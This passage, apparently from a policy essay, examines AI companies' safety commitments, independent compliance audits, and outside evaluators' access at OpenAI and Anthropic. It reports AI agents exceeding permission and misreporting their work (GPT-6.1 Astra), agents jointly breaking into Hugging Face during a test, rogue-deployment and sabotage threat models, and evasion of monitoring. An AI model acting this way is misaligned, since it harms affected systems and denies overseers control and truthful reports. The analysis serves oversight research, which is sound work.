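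It isn't certain that OpenAI broke its promise. One source told Kahn that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or hardly anything until the final year. If it meant 5% a year, the team was due only about 4% of the July 2023 total by the time OpenAI disbanded it. Kahn doesn't report how much the team received, so a share far below 20% could be consistent with that reading. OpenAI also made the promise to the effort, not to a particular team, and the four years don't end until July 2027, so it could still claim that safety research elsewhere in the company counts.

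That defence is technically possible, but it makes the promise almost worthless. The company used a large, precise percentage to show it was serious, but outsiders couldn't find out what it was a percentage of or when it was due. Leading the team evidently didn't help Leike, who resigned complaining of a shortage of computing power. The dispute would have been easy to settle if the company had published the total computing power it had secured by July 2023, with a minimum amount for each year.

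Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work" as the stakes rose with each new model. They wanted to put more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. According to Holmes, OpenAI also said it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm. Safety researchers may have more influence on a model if they work alongside the people building it. Holmes was sceptical, and thought the new structure appeared to put more power directly under Altman.

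By August 2024, nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of highly capable AI had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). Campbell testified that OpenAI dissolved her team at the end of that year. The company let its members look for other jobs there, but she saw none in which she could continue her work, and about half the team left. People leave companies for many reasons, so these departures don't show that executives overruled safety staff, but they did leave fewer people who might object to the next launch.

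### The release that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release, because of its own test results. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it reported its work to users (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The model was sometimes dishonest about which actions it had taken and sometimes acted without the user's permission, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*.

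Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness", meaning giving up when a task becomes difficult. A model that stops at every obstacle isn't very useful. But if a very persistent model is asked to fix a program and lacks permission to open a file, it might look for a way around the restriction and then not mention this when it reports that the job is done. GPT-6.1 Astra was better at persisting than earlier models, but fell short on scope and honesty.

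This is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a planned launch over a safety result. Holding back a product costs money, and it is embarrassing to admit that a model acts without permission and misreports what it did. If OpenAI only wanted to look careful, it could have given a more flattering explanation. The company had already delayed Astra's release in August to strengthen its security, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

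The public knows much less about how OpenAI reached the decision. Jain's reported statement doesn't include a score or define the bar, so outsiders can't tell whether the model missed it narrowly or whether models already on sale would have passed. They also can't tell whether Jain's team persuaded reluctant executives or everyone agreed from the start. If everyone agreed, the decision is little evidence of what happens when the safety team and the chief executive disagree. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision first, so it isn't clear that OpenAI would have announced it.

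OpenAI also had commercial and political reasons to delay releasing the model. Businesses don't want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes its work. In the same few days, OpenAI had suspended training of its most powerful models after a separate incident, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from developing new ones without more safeguards. OpenAI was also about to apologise to Australia for unauthorised access to government websites. Even an executive who cared only about revenue would have had good reason not to release the model then.

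The company would face a harder test if customers loved a model that could help a few of them build a biological weapon. Customers wouldn't notice the defect, and most of the people at risk would never have used the product.

Outsiders can check a related behaviour in the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which rarely exploited loopholes in Gray Swan's tests. That is encouraging, but exploiting a loophole in a test is different from exceeding a user's permission. If OpenAI published results for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the tests that led to the delay, readers could see whether it had fixed the problem or changed its standard.

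### Which of these would a veto have stopped?

Companies can also avoid a safeguard by interpreting their own threshold narrowly. Critics say OpenAI did this with its misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, and xAI with its limit on lying for Grok Code Fast 1. The table sorts the cases by how safety staff, or the safeguards they were meant to apply, were overruled or bypassed, and gives the likely effect of a formal veto over releases.

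| Mechanism | Case | Best public evidence | Would a veto have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping a review | GPT-4 in Bing in India | Campbell's sworn testimony | Only if its holder had known about the test |
| Trying to skip a review | GPT-4 Turbo | Murati's sworn testimony | It wasn't needed, because she sent the model for review |
| Shortening a review | GPT-4o | Anonymous staff, with the single week confirmed by OpenAI's side | Only if its holder thought a week was too short |
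| Withholding resources | Superalignment | Six anonymous sources and Leike's public posts | No, because there was no release to stop |
| Reading a threshold narrowly | GPT-5.3-Codex and Grok Code Fast 1 | The companies' own documents and statements | Only if its holder rejected the company's reading |

Reforms that focus on vetoes would therefore miss much of the problem. In India, the joint safety board already had the right to review the model first. A technical lock would have helped more, by preventing Microsoft from running a new model for customers until the board had recorded its approval. It would also stop a team that had honestly misunderstood the rule.

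The argument over GPT-4 Turbo was about who decides whether a model needs a review. OpenAI has since given its Safety Advisory Group the final say when it's unclear whether the framework covers a model. Under that rule, an executive's claim that the lawyers had exempted a model wouldn't settle the matter, provided the group heard about the model in time. With GPT-4 Turbo, Murati found out only because she checked what Altman had told her.

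A minimum testing period, starting when testers receive the version the company intends to release, would address the rushed testing of GPT-4o. But a small update might not need the full period, and a company fixing a dangerous flaw should be able to release the fix quickly. The chair of the safety group could have the power to shorten the period in such cases, as long as the executive responsible for the launch didn't have that power.

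The board could approve an amount of computing power for the safety team each year and have someone outside the research leadership report how much the team received. Executives could still argue that a product needed the chips more, but they would have to make that case to the directors instead of repeatedly refusing the team's requests.

The narrow readings of safety commitments may not have involved overruling anybody. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group was among the experts who judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. If its members sincerely agreed with the company's reading, a veto would not have changed the outcome. There is also no public account of anyone at xAI objecting to its decision on Grok Code Fast 1.

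### Why nearly all the cases come from OpenAI

OpenAI may not be the only company that has rushed safety tests. More is known about its conduct, which may be partly because many well-known employees have left and Musk, a wealthy competitor, paid lawyers to question its former executives under oath. Those lawyers chose witnesses and questions that would help Musk, and they had no reason to look for times when Altman accepted a delay that safety staff had asked for. Staff who get their way also rarely tell journalists about it.

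Disputes at other companies are much harder to see. Google published its Gemini 2.5 Pro model card late, but the public doesn't know whether anyone on its safety team objected. Anthropic disclosed its late tests in 2024, but it chose what to disclose. Microsoft appears in this record only because of its dealings with OpenAI.

xAI shows best why nobody should rank companies by the number of known overrides. Questioned by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. The experts behind the AI Safety Index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and executives can't overrule a team that doesn't exist.

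Companies could make the comparison fairer by stating in each system card how long the final version was tested, whether the safety body recommended release, and whether executives followed its advice. Disclosing this would not help anyone build a weapon or steal a model. A false statement would also be riskier than saying nothing, because a former employee might later be asked the same questions under oath.

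## How would an independent audit of a safety framework work?

Records the companies probably still hold could settle some disputes at OpenAI. Microsoft should know when customers in India first used GPT-4 through Bing, and the joint safety board should know when it approved the model. Anyone allowed to see both dates could tell whether the approval came first. The public learned about the issue only when a former employee mentioned it in court, more than three years later.

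A compliance review would let an independent party see such records. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no practical guidance on running one, so they provide some in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. They don't address whether a framework is adequate, and they divide the design of a review into six choices.

### Six choices

For each choice, Homewood and colleagues suggest a minimalist option, a comprehensive one and something in between. The table gives the two extremes.

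| Choice | Minimalist | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm with specialists in areas such as AI testing and cybersecurity |
| What evidence do they see? | Public documents, organisation charts, board minutes, signed statements and interviews with senior executives | All of that, plus internal procedures, messages, staff interviews, system logs, test results and the models themselves |
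| How do they judge adherence? | They grade the company against the framework's own wording | They test a detailed list of specific actions that the framework implies |
| What does the company publish? | The fact that a review took place | A summary report, with detailed results going privately to governments, industry bodies and business customers |
| How do the findings affect decisions? | They delay nothing | The company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas |
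| When does a review happen? | Whenever the company wants one | Every 12 months |

The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have long experience of compliance work and of keeping clients' information confidential, but they know little about frontier AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but had never done a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues were writing, so it makes sense to combine the two. A law firm could also do the audit, and legal privilege might then protect its findings from disclosure, which would suit a company worried about lawsuits better than it would suit the public.

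The choice of evidence probably matters most. With the minimalist option, a reviewer of OpenAI would learn that the company has a Safety Advisory Group and who sits on it, but probably not whether the group had time to study the test results before GPT-4o launched. To find that out, they would need messages, dated documents and conversations with the people who did the work.

Publication is the weakest part of the minimalist design. The company announces that a review happened but decides whether to reveal the result, so it could fail a review and still advertise that it had been reviewed.

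Even the comprehensive option lets the company decide how the review affects its actions. Before the review, the company decides which areas count as "key" and which actions it would delay if it fell short in them. It can also choose which of the reviewer's findings it agrees with. If executives dispute a finding a week before a launch, this design doesn't prevent them from going ahead.

Annual reviews are also slow. A reviewer who came each January would have examined GPT-4o's rushed tests eight months after people started using the model. Homewood and colleagues consider reviews triggered by events such as a release, but think these could burden a company with many models. They let companies mix options, so a company could combine a full annual review with a short check of the sign-off records before each major launch.

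They believe leading companies could manage either the minimalist or the middle version in a first review. In the middle version, an accounting firm and an AI evaluator read internal procedures and interview staff, and the company publishes the overall result. This is the least thorough review that would tell outsiders anything useful. Anthropic, which has promised a compliance review about once a year, could choose to do considerably more.

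### Checking a single promise

Homewood and colleagues give the example of a typical commitment to "solicit internal and external feedback on the capabilities report". A company could keep this promise, at least literally, by emailing the report to one friendly professor the night before the release decision. A reviewer with only the wording to go on would have to call that compliance or rely on their own sense of what the company meant.

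The comprehensive approach avoids this by turning the promise into controls, which are specific actions that either happened or didn't. For this clause, the controls might be that at least two outside experts receive the full report five working days before the decision, and that whoever approves the release answers each objection in writing. Because the clause itself doesn't specify details such as the five days, the company should agree on the controls with the reviewer beforehand and publish them. Otherwise it could define its promises so loosely that it always passes.

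A reviewer would need records like the ones below to test those controls. The last column roughly follows Homewood and colleagues' ratings for each type of evidence.

| Record | What the reviewer could learn from it | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| The written procedure for the report | Who must ask for feedback, and by when | Low |
| Dated drafts and the final report | Whether the experts saw the full version, and what changed afterwards | High, because it contains test results |
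| Invitations and approval emails | Whom the company asked, and how long they had | Medium |
| The feedback and staff messages about it | What people objected to, and how managers reacted | High |
| Replies from the outside experts to the reviewer's own questions | Whether they really received the report and had time to read it | Low |
| Interviews with staff | Whether people felt free to object | Medium |
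| The sign-off record | Whether the decision came after the feedback | Medium |

With these, the reviewer might report that the company followed the procedure for three models but asked for feedback on a fourth only after an executive had approved its release. That finding would be far more useful than a grade of "partially compliant".

A minimalist reviewer would see hardly any of these records and might have to rely on a manager's signed statement that the company had asked for feedback. But contacting the outside experts is one of the best checks. It costs little, exposes few secrets and would be hard to fake, so even a company that wants a cheap review should allow it.

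Interviews are less reliable because employees may hold back out of fear of retaliation or because their pay depends on the launch. They may also move sensitive conversations to channels that leave no record. Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys and private interviews, and cite research in which employees told reviewers about problems they had kept from senior managers.

### How confident can an auditor be?

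*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how hard the auditor looked. A high level means that the auditor is confident in the conclusion, even if the conclusion is that the company's safeguards are terrible. The audits would be broader than a compliance review, because auditors would compare a company's practices with laws and industry best practice as well as with its own promises.

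| Level | Time and access | What auditors could catch | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks. They query several versions of a model and see a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months. They see internal records and part of the model's workings, and interview staff | Sloppy work, cherry-picked test results and ignored procedures in the areas they examine | Problems in other areas, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
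| AAL-3, high | Years. They have full access to every model and can examine anything | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. They inspect hardware and make surprise visits | Deliberate deception by a determined company | Entirely new ways of cheating, and hardware compromised before it arrived |

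In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the best existing assessments reached AAL-1. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of 2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if serious investment began soon, but they were very unsure of both dates.

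The cost estimates are also rough. An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. The price is hardly an obstacle for companies that spend billions on computing power, but staff time and delays could matter more.

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is the important one for finding out whether a company keeps its promises. Auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust at AAL-1, but check it at AAL-2. They could confirm, for example, that staff followed the release procedure for a particular model. They would also see records of how the company allocated its computing power. With those records, an auditor could have worked out how much computing power OpenAI's Superalignment team received, but not what total the promised 20% referred to.

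An auditor can also assess a model correctly but misjudge the company, because a developer's public product may be well guarded while its staff use a more dangerous model internally. An auditor who had examined only the products OpenAI sold could have given them an accurate clean report the week before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company. They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change, such as when the company gives a model new tools or loosens a filter.

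### The industry's narrower version

*Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) describes a smaller role for outsiders. In it, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, reports on its members' practices. An outside assessor can check a company's tests by rerunning them or examining the reasoning behind them, or can test the model with different methods. The company can also bring in outside experts, such as biologists, to help with its own tests. Their help may improve the tests, but it isn't an independent check on them.

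Checking whether tests measure what they are meant to measure is valuable. An assessor might discover that a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon actually measures knowledge of textbook microbiology. A compliance reviewer could miss this, because staff would have run the test exactly as the framework required.

But the Forum explicitly excludes broader auditing and assessments of regulatory compliance. Its assessors may check whether tests met the company's internal requirements. It says much less about how to check the rest of a framework, such as who approved a release and what they knew at the time.

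The two accounts also differ on how much auditors should see. The Forum wants assessors to have "only the minimum information necessary", whereas Brundage and colleagues want auditors eventually to see as much as a trusted internal engineer does. The Forum's rule makes sense for a narrow technical test, since someone rerunning a set of biology questions doesn't need board minutes. It works badly for detecting breaches, because the company would usually decide what was necessary and could withhold the record that showed a breach.

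The Forum would also let sufficiently independent company staff do some of the open-ended testing. Boeing's experience suggests that this could be risky. Boeing employees used to certify parts of the company's aircraft for the American regulator, and in internal surveys cited by Brundage and colleagues, 39% of them reported undue pressure from management. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which was certified under this arrangement, killed 346 people.

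### How much should a clean report reassure anyone?

A simple calculation shows why an auditor's access matters so much. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a company has seriously breached its framework, and that the auditor never accuses a company that has complied. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often such breaches happen or how many an auditor would catch.

If 30 of 100 companies like this have committed a breach, and an auditor who can read internal records catches 80% of breaches, the auditor will expose 24 companies and give the other 76 a clean report. Six of those 76 will still have committed a breach, so the chance that a company has committed one falls from 30% to about 8% after a clean report.

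Now suppose the auditor sees only policies and executives' statements, and would catch 30% of breaches. The auditor exposes nine companies and clears 91, of which 21 have committed a breach. A company with a clean report therefore has about a 23% chance of having committed a breach, compared with 30% before the audit, so the audit should hardly change what an outsider believes.

In general, if the auditor would catch a share *d* of breaches, the chance of a breach after a clean report is

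$$\frac{0.3(1-d)}{0.3(1-d)+0.7}$$

Both auditors could truthfully write that they found no serious breach. A reader who doesn't know what access each auditor had can't tell whether the remaining risk is 8% or 23%.

An auditor who is afraid to report bad news creates the same problem as one who can't find it. If an auditor detects 80% of breaches but reports only half of those, a clean report still leaves about a 20% chance of a breach. Years of negotiation over access could be wasted if the company can punish the auditor for using it.

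A second auditor helps only if the two would catch different breaches. Two auditors who each catch 30% of breaches, independently of each other, would together bring the risk down to about 17%. If both read the same documents, they will probably miss the same breaches, and the risk will stay close to 23%.

Real auditors also make false accusations. If the better auditor wrongly accused one in ten of the companies that had complied, seven of the 31 companies accused would be innocent. Companies should therefore be able to correct factual errors in a draft report, as Brundage and colleagues propose, but not rewrite its conclusions.

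### Secrets, skills and vague promises

Companies' most natural objection is that auditors could leak their secrets. They may learn how a company trains its models and where its security is weak. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also describe a case in which an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a flaw during a compliance review and later used it to access data belonging to the bank Capital One.

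Companies can reduce the risk of leaks by having auditors read sensitive documents on site, recording every file they open and dividing the most sensitive material among different people. They already show secrets to financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers under similar rules. Much of the evidence of whether a company kept its commitments is also less dangerous to share than the objection suggests. For example, none of the records needed to check the promise about feedback includes a model's weights. Limiting how auditors handle information is a better response to the risk of leaks than refusing to show them a sign-off record.

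The shortage of auditors is harder to fix. Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations specialising in safety evaluation employ only a few hundred people who focus on frontier AI. If every developer wanted the most thorough kind of audit at once, there wouldn't be enough people to do it. Mixed teams would help, since an accountant can check dates and approvals while a specialist examines the tests. Universities could train more people in the technical skills, but this will take time, and hiring quickly could produce auditors who don't understand what they are auditing.

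Vague promises, such as reducing a risk "sufficiently", are also difficult to audit. Controls help, and so does specifying what will trigger an action. For example, Anthropic wrote that it "may" consult outside experts before its final decisions, and Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company could instead say what would require it to consult them.

A reviewer can also help without finding a breach, by reporting that a promise is too vague to assess. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a reviewer preparing a list of controls would have had to ask OpenAI whether a High rating for cyber capability was enough to require misalignment safeguards. OpenAI would have had to commit to an answer before it had a launch to defend.

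### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

A company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one, give it a narrow task and replace it if it becomes troublesome. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million from consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. The firm had strong reasons not to upset Enron, and it sometimes checked work it had helped to design. Enron's collapse was one of the scandals that led Congress to create a public body to oversee the auditors of listed companies.

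An auditor also has its reputation to protect, since nobody will pay much for the approval of a firm known to approve everything. This incentive is weaker when customers can't see how thorough the audit was, and weaker still when only a few developers buy audits, because losing one client could cost the auditor much of its income.

In September 2026, after several chief executives had called for embedded evaluators, more than 100 researchers and other specialists signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum brings together organisations that evaluate AI. It set five conditions:

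1. Evaluators control what they write and disclose conflicts of interest. No frontier AI company owns or governs them, they have no other significant business with the company, and their pay doesn't depend on what they find.
2. The company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the board. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect such things as security, privacy and intellectual property.
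4. The company doesn't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, for example by suing them, and they can be confident of keeping their funding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

These conditions would strengthen a compliance review just as much. Direct contact with the board would be especially useful because directors wouldn't have to rely on executives to tell them about a dispute.

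The conditions leave two large gaps. They give evaluators no power to delay a launch, and they don't settle who should pay. Even if a company paid a fixed fee whatever the findings, it could choose not to renew the contract of an auditor whose findings it disliked. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. For example, all developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign the auditors and pay them from it. This would remove auditors' temptation to please a client, but it would work only if companies joined the scheme or a law made them.

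Accreditation is meant to ensure that auditors are competent. The White House Accord sets no qualifications for its external auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent checks on the assessors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so her company would probably benefit from such rules.

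Her argument is still a good one, and Brundage and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, though some of them also work for organisations that evaluate AI and so have an interest too. They propose tiered accreditation for auditors and a government-backed nonprofit that could inspect them and revoke their credentials. Accreditation could reward big firms for their experience with paperwork and shut out small groups that understand the models. Brundage and colleagues would let people without accreditation do technical work under an accredited lead auditor, which seems a sensible compromise.

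### When an audit makes things worse

A weak audit can do harm if people believe it. A company might use a clean report to reassure customers and regulators who would otherwise ask more questions. Financial auditors have long struggled with this problem, because the public tends to think an audit guarantees there is no fraud, while auditors promise only reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues say that financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

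A clean compliance report would be especially easy to misread, because many readers would take a finding that the company had followed its framework to mean that its models were safe.

Auditors can make this mistake less likely by stating on the first page what they examined, what the company refused to show them and how much they took on trust. They should also give the version of the framework they used, since a company may have loosened a rule shortly before they arrived. If a company withholds a record without a good reason, the auditor should assume that the record might have shown a breach, and say so in the report, because otherwise a company could get a cleaner report by showing its auditor less.

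## What happened when companies let outside evaluators in?

Companies have let outsiders in by stages since October 2025, and METR has taken part in almost every stage. It started by reviewing Anthropic's report on its own models, and a year later six METR staff had laptops and office space at Anthropic. METR doesn't accept payment for this work, but the companies give it free access to their models.

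### Reviewing Anthropic's account of itself

Anthropic writes risk reports to explain why it thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR published its first review of one of these reports in October 2025 and another review in March 2026. Both reviews concerned sabotage, in which a model secretly undermines the work of the people relying on it.

In the March review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR accepted that the sabotage risk was low but questioned parts of the argument. According to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*, METR worried that the model might recognise when it was being tested. If the model behaved well only in tests, Anthropic's results would look better than they should. METR also thought some misbehaviour might have gone unnoticed.

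METR was harsher about the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field, and cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR said that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More seriously, it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research long before automating all of it.

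METR could be this specific because it had seen more than the public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists an internal Anthropic review of the report, some results of monitoring for signs of faster research, the survey questions, and details of follow-up with the people surveyed. METR also had five passages, obtained during its previous review, that Anthropic had removed from a public report.

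METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for different reasons. Its own tests had since suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on what Anthropic had presented.

Anthropic prepared changes in response, and METR expected the public report to reflect them. METR published two reviews, one of the report it first received and one that accounted for the changes, and advised readers to start with the first. If it had published only the second, readers wouldn't have known how weak the original argument was.

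### One report on four companies

In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR planned to go beyond commenting on other people's reports. It wanted to assess whole companies instead of single models and combine the results into public assessments of the industry.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first attempt, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, agreed with the company on what private information could be made public, and then wrote the joint report.

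METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have made it very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially in the following months.

The companies had no right to approve the joint report, which METR considered an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But METR acknowledged that any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out, at any point before it approved the use of its private information. Readers wouldn't know if a fifth company had joined and then left because it disliked its confidential report.

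Companies could also redact or anonymise private information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and says it removed some interesting supporting details without telling readers. It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little to do with its main question. METR admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected both the rules and its own judgement calls.

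A commenter on METR's summary thought the evaluator needed the relationship more than the company needed the evaluation. That was probably true in May, when METR published the report. It became less true in September, when six companies promised to have an external auditor or evaluator by signing the White House Accord.

### After the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack.

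On 26 August METR published a short independent investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Those who joined the attack seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI published its own account on the same day, so readers could compare the two.

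OpenAI had started these agents itself, so this differed somewhat from the scenario METR had assessed in the spring. But METR had warned that agents might soon do more without permission, and they did so within two months of its report.

An investigation like this depends on somebody noticing the incident. Hugging Face had a reason to look for intruders and to tell people about them, but June's intrusion into an Australian government site took much longer to come to light. Another limit is that METR investigated the agents, rather than whether OpenAI's staff had followed the company's own procedures when they set up the test, which is where a compliance reviewer would probably start.

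In a second project, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the building.

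The two researchers were allowed to look closely at a sensitive system and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting the safeguards it was using, but they hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

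### Anthropic and OpenAI promise employee-like access

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. As a first step, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems.

The companies then had to negotiate terms. In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. The central difficulty, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, is that the information a company most wants to protect may also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR publicly proposed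 that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access.

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has described its terms at OpenAI in the most detail.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
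|---|---|---|
| Who is inside? | Six METR staff | Apollo (six people for four months), METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What can they assess? | Risks, incidents and safety practices across the company | A separate topic for each organisation. Apollo must keep to agreed claims, models and periods |
| What can they see? | Internal tools and systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do | What each assessment needs, such as source code, training data and unfinished versions of models |
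| Can they talk to staff? | Anthropic encourages staff to treat them like colleagues who work on alignment | Apollo can talk to employees OpenAI has approved, and can suggest others |
| Do they need permission to publish? | No | Apollo can publish independent conclusions |
| What can the company remove? | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because it is unfavourable |
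| Can they discuss redactions? | Yes, and METR can dispute them publicly | Yes, Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

The news reports differ on what Anthropic can withhold from METR. NDTV describes customer data, privileged material and model architecture as off limits to METR, while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes similar categories as material Anthropic can redact from what METR publishes. This matters because METR can consider evidence that is redacted only from its publications, but not evidence it never sees.

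METR is also the only evaluator with this much access to Anthropic. The company is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow topic and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Evaluators in any tier could say "we worked with Anthropic", so it's worth checking which tier they are in.

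OpenAI gave each evaluator a different subject. Apollo will test four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' controls, that demanding tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that the scope of a second METR assessment, on whether OpenAI's systems would recognise such misbehaviour, was still under discussion. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's own safety tests are good enough.

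Goodfire, which studies what happens inside a model as it works, fits the word "assessor" least well. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish what it learns, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work could well make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't much of a check on the company.

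### What Apollo can do with an employee's account

Apollo can't publish information based on its discussions with OpenAI's employees unless it can establish the facts independently or OpenAI formally attests to them. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitoring system for a week in September. If the logs Apollo can see have a week-long gap, Apollo can publish the finding. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. If OpenAI refuses, readers learn that the company declined to attest to something and which conclusion was weakened as a result, but they may never learn that the monitoring system was switched off.

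The rule has some advantages. Employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours, so a careful evaluator would want to check their stories. An attestation is also riskier for the company than an informal remark, because it puts the company's name to a statement that somebody might later prove false.

But it works badly for events that leave few records. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o in a single week, the main complaint was that staff felt pressured to hurry. Nobody logs that kind of pressure, and a company would have little reason to attest to it. Apollo's terms could prevent an evaluator from reporting the complaint even if ten employees made it.

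OpenAI also approves the employees Apollo can speak to. If other employees approach the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who wanted to tell Apollo something in confidence would therefore risk her manager finding out.

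### Did OpenAI keep Altman's pledge?

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access has "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She asked people to imagine being an employee who can discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

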